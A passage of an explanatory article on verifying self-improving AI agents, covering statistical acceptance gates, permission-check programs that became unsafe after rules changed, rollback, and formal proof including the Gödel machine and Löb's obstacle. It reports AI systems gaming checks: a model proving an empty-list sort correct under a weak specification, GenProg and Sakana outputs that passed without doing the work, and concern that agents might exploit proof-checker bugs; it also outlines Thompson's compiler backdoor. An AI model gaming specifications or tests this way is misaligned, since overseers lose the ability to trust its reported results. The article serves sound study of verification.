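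If every proposal were unacceptable, TRUST's limit would also cap the chance of accepting any of them at 30 percent. TRUST's test becomes less strict as it accepts changes, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine's becomes stricter with every round.

The comparison used two language models and three sets of tasks: the Wikipedia questions, reading comprehension with some arithmetic, and programming problems. Each gate had five runs of 30 rounds for each of the six combinations of model and task set, and the results were judged on 300 held-out tasks. The table gives averages over all six combinations.

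| Gate | Final gain | Accepted changes that did not improve the agent | Improving changes that the gate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding | 2.8 points | 0% | 1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14% |

TRUST cut the share of accepted changes that were ineffective or harmful from 45.6 to 2.8 percent. The 2.8 percent is less precise than it looks, because the published margins of error imply that it comes from two of 30 runs. PACE's 1.1 percent comes from one run, so the two gates can't be ranked on this measure.

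The effect on the final agent was much smaller. TRUST finished only 1.2 points ahead of the simple gate on average, and behind it in two of the six combinations. Sun and colleagues similarly found that a stricter rule ended at about the same level as looser ones. A strict gate prevents most mistakes but also rejects most improvements, and later changes can often make up for a bad one that a loose gate accepts. The stronger case for TRUST is stability, since runs with the simple gate fell at some point an average of 5 points below their earlier best, compared with 0.05 points for runs with TRUST.

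The agents also started with flaws that the researchers had planted. One scaffold contained an instruction to answer every question with the title of the first article shown and ignore the rest. Repairing such a flaw brings a very large gain. The Hoeffding version of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes in all its runs, and the published averages imply that each raised the score by 27 to 29 points, about as much as TRUST gained in the same settings over 30 rounds. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether a gate would accept one obvious repair and then reject changes that would spoil it. Scaffold evolution that starts from a good agent typically gains a few points at most, and no gate can reliably distinguish such a gain from luck on 40 tasks.

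The agents could change their scaffolds only by choosing from 20 kinds of edit, such as adding a rule or a memory, rather than by rewriting source code freely. This restriction limited the damage a bad change could do.

### When the conditions change

All these gates test a change on tasks like those the agent will face later. If the agent's job changes, a version that passed a sound test may no longer be safe to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (October 2026), using small programs that must check for permission before each protected action, such as writing a file.

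A language model repeatedly rewrote these programs to make them more efficient. A common optimisation was to store the result of a user's permission check and check again only if the version number of the user's access token had changed. This passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that a user's permission could also depend on another person's. Withdrawing that person's permission did not change the version number of the user's token, so the optimised program went on acting without authorisation. The original program stayed correct because it checked permission every time. Langdon's three edits to GPengine had the same weakness, because they were correct only while the rest of the program stayed the same.

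The main experiment covered 48 runs that used search components from OpenEvolve, an open-source program, and from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both keep an archive of earlier versions with their scores. After the rules changed, new tests exposed the fault, but the archive still held the old scores. In 22 of the 48 runs, the system kept selecting the same unsafe program until the run ended at 100 edits, even though the archive also contained a correct one. In one of these runs, correct versions from the 9th and 13th edits were available, but the system kept selecting a version from the 3rd edit because of its score under the old rules.

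All 22 failures came from programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited. In a separate experiment with Casbin, a real permission system, the failures came from Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs instead, so the 22 failures don't mean that GPT is generally the more dangerous editor.

The remedy was to run the archived programs on the new tests and replace their scores. The next table compares runs with and without this step after 60 edits. A program is unsafe if it does anything unauthorised. It is fully correct only if it is safe and completes all the permitted work, so a program can't pass by refusing everything.

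| | Unsafe, main tests | Fully correct, main tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores kept | 22 of 48 | 7 | 25 of 48 | 6 |
| Scores replaced | 0 of 48 | 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 |

The number of unsafe programs left in use can depend on which version the system re-tests. In a related experiment with 72 runs, 22 unsafe programs stayed in use when the system re-tested only the version that the language model would edit next. When it re-tested the version that would run, the main tests found no unsafe programs still in use and the independent tests found two.

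### Rollback and pausing

An unsafe program can also stay in use when the rules have not changed. Most gates, including TRUST, keep the current version if they reject every proposal, which is sensible if the current version works. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each try to repair 42 programs that were already failing, with two proposals per attempt. In 14 cases the tests rejected both proposals and the current program. Keeping the current version left a failing program running in all of these cases, whereas going back to the original program restored safety in each one.

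Rolling back to an older version is safe only if that version passes the current tests. In the experiment with 72 runs, the researchers retested the last version in each run that had passed every test under the old rules, this time under the new rules. Of these versions, 20 were unsafe and 15 had other errors, so rolling back to the "last known good" version would have been the wrong choice in almost half the runs.

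Rollback sometimes fails because no earlier version is correct. In another experiment, a new rule required a receipt for each action, which made every archived program wrong, including the original. The system could then either keep running a faulty program or pause until it had a repair. Of 24 runs, 23 had a working repair after one round of edits, and the other needed two. Pausing meant that run lost a round of work, but it prevented unauthorised actions in the meantime.

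These safeguards still allowed useful optimisation. In the largest experiment, with 288 runs, programs that had to pass every test in every round and programs protected by rollback both ended fully correct and cost 43 percent less to run than the originals. With weaker checks in the first three rounds and no rollback, the savings reached 61 percent, but only 193 of the 288 final programs were fully correct. These savings exclude the cost of testing, which was greater than the savings when each version handled only one batch of work before being replaced. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including testing was 35 to 37 percent lower.

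The starting point for a repair also mattered. Three weaker language models spent six rounds repairing the 42 failing programs. When they edited the failing version, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with only one when they started again from the original. The starting point made little difference for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which repaired nearly all the programs either way.

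Zhang and colleagues had several advantages that the developer of a coding agent would lack. They started from programs they knew to be correct, had exact rules about what was allowed, and supplied new tests when the rules changed. Outside the laboratory, someone would first have to notice that the conditions had changed. The language models that did the editing also stayed the same, so a bad change could not impair the system's ability to repair itself the way it could in an agent that rewrites its own editing tools.

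Even with these advantages, re-testing missed some errors. The independent tests combined events in ways the main tests did not, for instance by mixing requests for different resources. One program that passed all the main tests stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. When permissions changed, checking one request updated the shared number, and the program then treated its outdated decision about another request as current. In another run, the selected program was correct after 20 edits, unsafe after 63, correct after 68 and unsafe after 93. The system re-tested its archive throughout, but each time the program became unsafe, a new edit had introduced a fault that the main tests didn't cover.

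## Formal proof as a way to verify self-improvement

A proof can cover every combination of events, including those that Zhang and colleagues' tests missed. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer does the checking because there are usually too many steps for a person.

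Much of the recent work uses Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. This is the main attraction for self-improvement, because people could accept a change from an agent they don't trust if it came with a proof they could check.

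However, a proof establishes only the statement as written. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, uses a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a statement can go wrong. This version says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, which is false in Lean because its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier.

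### Proving a wrong sorting program correct

Suppose an agent rewrites the sorting routine in its scaffold and has to prove that the new version is correct. The engineer's specification requires that no item in the output be larger than the item after it. The agent submits this:

```
def sort(items):
    return []
```

Suppose a sorting program is required only to produce output in which no neighbouring items are in the wrong order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no neighbouring items. The proof is valid, and the proof checker's kernel accepts it. GenProg passed the tests at Lincoln Laboratory with a program of this kind, and requiring a proof of the same property would not have ruled it out.

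The specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Several obvious ways of adding this are still too weak, as the input 5, 3, 3 shows:

| The output must be in order and… | Wrong output that satisfies the specification |
|---|---|
| (no further condition) | empty list |
| have as many items as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| contain the same values as the input | 3, 5 |
| have as many items and the same values | 3, 5, 5 |
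| contain each value as often as the input does | none |

The last specification allows only one output for each list of numbers. But it doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would also be correct, even though twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orders.

A language model has exploited a very similar gap. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, describe a task to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the result to be in order and to meet this condition for every x:

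x is in the result if and only if (x is in the input and x occurs exactly once in the result)

The model returned an empty list and proved it correct. With an empty result, both sides of the condition are false for every x, so the condition holds. Whoever wrote the specification presumably wanted every input value to appear exactly once. Because the count is inside the brackets, a program can leave out any values and still satisfy the condition.

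A weak specification can also go unnoticed because the program happens to be correct. In *VeriContest* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct binary search along with its own specification, which required only that the result contain two numbers. The program passed the proof checker and the tests, but a program that returned any two numbers would also have met the specification.

### The Gödel machine

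The most ambitious proposal for using proof in self-improvement is much older than today's agents. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. (The Darwin Gödel Machine borrows the name but uses benchmark scores instead of proofs.)

The machine starts with a program for acting in its environment, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates possible new programs together with proofs until it proves a statement of this form:

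utility of switching to the new program now > utility of keeping the current program and searching further

The machine then runs the new program, which can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher. The expected utility of continuing to search includes every better rewrite that might be found later, so the machine switches only if waiting would be worse. Schmidhuber proves that each switch is optimal in this sense if the axioms are consistent. The utility also includes a rewrite's effect on all later rewrites. Most experiments with self-rewriting agents never measured this effect.

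No practical version exists, partly because the search takes so long. The searcher runs small programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. If the right program is 20 instructions long and there are 10 possible instructions, the search can take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Language models now find proofs far more efficiently, so search time is less of an obstacle than it was in 2003.

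The axioms are a harder problem because, for a coding agent, they would have to describe which problems users will bring, which solutions users will accept and how a language model will respond to a new prompt. Schmidhuber's machine can work with a vague description of its environment, but it can then prove fewer improvements. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that such proofs are difficult to obtain when people judge a system by noisy observations, so the design it proposes uses statistical evidence.

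Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, however good. He doesn't consider Rice's theorem a serious objection, because the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs and a real machine meets only finitely many events in its lifetime. His example of an easy proof is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to make. This closely resembles the improvements engineers can verify today.

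### Trusting a successor

An agent that relies on proofs runs into another difficulty when it builds a successor that reasons as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013. In outline:

1. Agent A acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe.
2. A considers building B, a faster agent that follows the same rule and also uses T.
3. A can't foresee all of B's actions, so it has to prove in advance that whatever B does will be safe.
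4. A knows that B will act only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, A needs the principle "if T proves a statement, that statement is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this principle for a particular statement only if it can prove the statement itself. If T proved the principle for every statement, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

So if T is consistent, A can't approve B in this way, even though B reasons exactly as A does.

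Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Adding "S is false" to T as an axiom gives a larger system that can prove that T does not prove S. This amounts to proving its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem the larger system is inconsistent. Since adding "S is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T already proves S.

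An agent could safely approve a successor that uses a weaker logical theory than its own, because a strong theory can prove that certain weaker ones are reliable. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that each agent in such a sequence would have to use a weaker theory than the one before, which undermines the goal of self-improvement.

There are partial solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which each agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. It calls them clever but somewhat nonstandard. It suggests instead letting the successor think but not act, perhaps by limiting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics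 that avoid the obstacle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor is more intelligent than its builder but must still be trustworthy.

Löb's theorem is a less serious obstacle if the agent has to submit every change to a fixed checker. The checker examines each proof as it arrives, so nobody has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. But the agent can't improve the checker this way. The theorem also matters little for the self-rewriting agents built so far, because they don't prove anything about their successors.

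### Proof-carrying code, CompCert and seL4

Engineers have used fixed checkers since the 1990s, when George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code. The programmer attaches a proof that the program obeys a safety policy, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the recipient has to trust only the checker and the policy. A self-rewriting agent could attach such a proof to every patch, although a safe patch may still be useless.

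Larger proofs cover whole programs. Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other C compilers on randomly generated programs. They found errors in the other compilers' middle stages, which optimise the code, but found none in CompCert's verified middle stages after about six years of processor time.

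CompCert's first stage, which had no proof at the time, contained errors. Another error came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which the proof assumed was correct. The description omitted a limit on the size of a number in one type of instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that didn't exist.

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls access to memory and devices. In 2009, after about 20 person-years of proof work, its developers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. They assumed that the hardware works as described. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. The proof was still valid, but seL4 needed a workaround on the affected chips.

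In these cases, the verified code was reliable, and the errors were in unverified code or in assumptions about the hardware. The main drawback was the labor required, since few projects could devote 20 person-years to a program of this size.

### Verified code written by AI

AI has made proofs of small programs much easier to produce. Bursuc and colleagues gave nine language models specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (which checks Rust programs) and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus fill in many proof steps automatically, whereas Lean usually requires more guidance. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

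By October 2026, few tasks in the older benchmarks remained unsolved. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, an Amazon system that runs many copies of Claude Fable 5 on parts of a proof. It settled all 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark, either proving the statement or proving it false. The best result that VERINA's developers reported in 2025 was 4.9 percent. EasyProver also settled 597 of 600 tasks in NTP4VC, which come from industrial and other existing verification projects.

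Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder set of tasks from Rust programs that solve coding problems. Proofs about these programs must handle details that mathematicians can ignore, such as numbers that become too large for the space reserved for them. With 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 52.7 percent of a sample of 2,000. It did best on statements about edge cases (84 percent) and worst on explicit contracts (31 percent), which set out what a function requires and guarantees. Some of the unresolved statements may be false, so EasyProver may have proved a larger share of the provable ones.

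Specifications have not improved as fast as provers. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks, about 9 percent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 percent had been translated poorly from another language. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, the benchmark that contained the faulty sorting task, and found errors in the reference specifications of 80 of its 161 tasks. CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reported a lower error rate for VERINA, with problems in 16 of 188 reference specifications.

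These audits also show that AI can help find bad specifications. But in 13 other CLEVER tasks, the English description had more than one reasonable meaning. Someone has to decide which meaning the user intended, and a proof can't settle that, even for a function of a few lines.

Some real software has also been formally verified. In the May 2026 talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's creator, presented a version of the compression library zlib that an AI system had converted from C. The AI proved that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but it would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. The converted library also passed the original tests, which presumably cover some of what the theorem leaves out.

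Trying to prove properties of a program can expose bugs even if the specification is incomplete. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that agents working almost without human help produced over 1,200 checked theorems about three software projects and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

### Seventeen million lines and one short statement

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

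They could do this so quickly because people had to read only the statement. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every number at which the function equals zero should have a real part of ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal version of this statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts had examined it carefully, and because it was published before anyone had a proof, nobody could have weakened it to suit Claude's.

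Dozens of people compiled the proof's Lean code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files and found that the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein's guide to the proof was still a working draft and left 13 intermediate claims unproved. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the hypothesis was true before they understood why. People would need the same kind of assurance about changes made by an AI system that is better at programming than they are.

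Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the kernel had failed to check part of a definition. An outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example.

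Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried that AI agents would look for bugs in the proof checker instead of writing difficult proofs, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted. Claude then wrote a new checker, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision and proved that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof assumes set theory is consistent. The proof also doesn't rule out bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code, so Breitner used AI to make a second version in Rust, con-ron. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

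Even in mathematics, the statement is not always so easy to check. Xena notes that one formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. OpenAI published Lean code for 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

There is no agreed formal statement of "this AI system is better". "The new version solves more of these 100 tasks" is precise, but running both versions is enough to check it, and the new version may have overfitted to the tasks. "The new version will solve more of the problems that users bring next year" is closer to what people want, but nobody can define those problems or what would count as solving them. Wang, Pradel and Liu examined patches by hand with the issue and the code in front of them. In most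 cases they couldn't decide whether the patch was right, and better provers would not have helped them decide.

### Thompson's compiler

A proof about source code can also miss a change that is not in the source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how this could happen in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Unix's C compiler was itself written in C, so an existing version of the compiler had to compile each new one. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

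1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and inserts a secret password.
2. Add more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions.
3. Compile this altered source and install the result.
4. Delete both additions from the source.

The source is now clean, but the installed compiler puts both additions back whenever it compiles a new version of itself. Someone could read every line of the source, or prove it correct, without finding them.

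David A. Wheeler later developed a defence that uses a second, unrelated compiler. An engineer compiles the original compiler's clean source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler has not been tampered with and its output doesn't vary from run to run, the final result should match the original compiler bit for bit. Breitner's two checkers reduce a similar risk, because the same bug is unlikely to affect both Lean's compiler and Rust's.

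An agent that rewrites its scaffold has a comparable weak point in its language model. If the model tends to write a certain fault, it may put that fault back in a later version after it has been removed from the scaffold. Unlike Thompson's additions, the fault would be visible in the new source. But Wheeler's comparison doesn't work here, because two different models would rarely write identical code even if both were sound.

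### What can be specified now

Several parts of a self-improving system have a specification that engineers could write today.

| Part | What to prove | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel for a graphics chip | It gives the same results as a simple reference program, within a stated rounding error | Its speed, and faults in the chip |
| Compiler | The machine code behaves as the source code requires | Mistakes in the source code |
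| Permission check | No protected action happens without permission under the stated rules | Whether the rules are right and up to date |
| File-editing tool | It changes only the passage it was told to change | Whether that was the right passage |
| Acceptance gate | It applies its rule correctly, and the agent cannot alter it | Whether the tasks reflect real work |

Requiring a formal proof would have ruled out the Sakana kernels that did no calculation, and engineers could have measured the speed of the rest.

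Partial proofs are already used for permission checks. Lean's website describes how Amazon's engineers verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. They prove security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results, so they still rely on testing to check that the code matches the model. A proof under the old rules also wouldn't have prevented the failures that Zhang and colleagues saw after the rules changed.

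An engineer could prove that training code carries out a stated procedure correctly, but not that the procedure will produce a more capable or honest model. Nobody can yet write an adequate specification for a model's weights, for the prompts and memories in a scaffold, or for an agent's choice of what to improve next. Many of the changes that helped self-rewriting agents most also lack an adequate specification. For example, an engineer could prove that the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent returns whichever of its attempts the model chooses, but would still need tests to find out whether the model chooses well.
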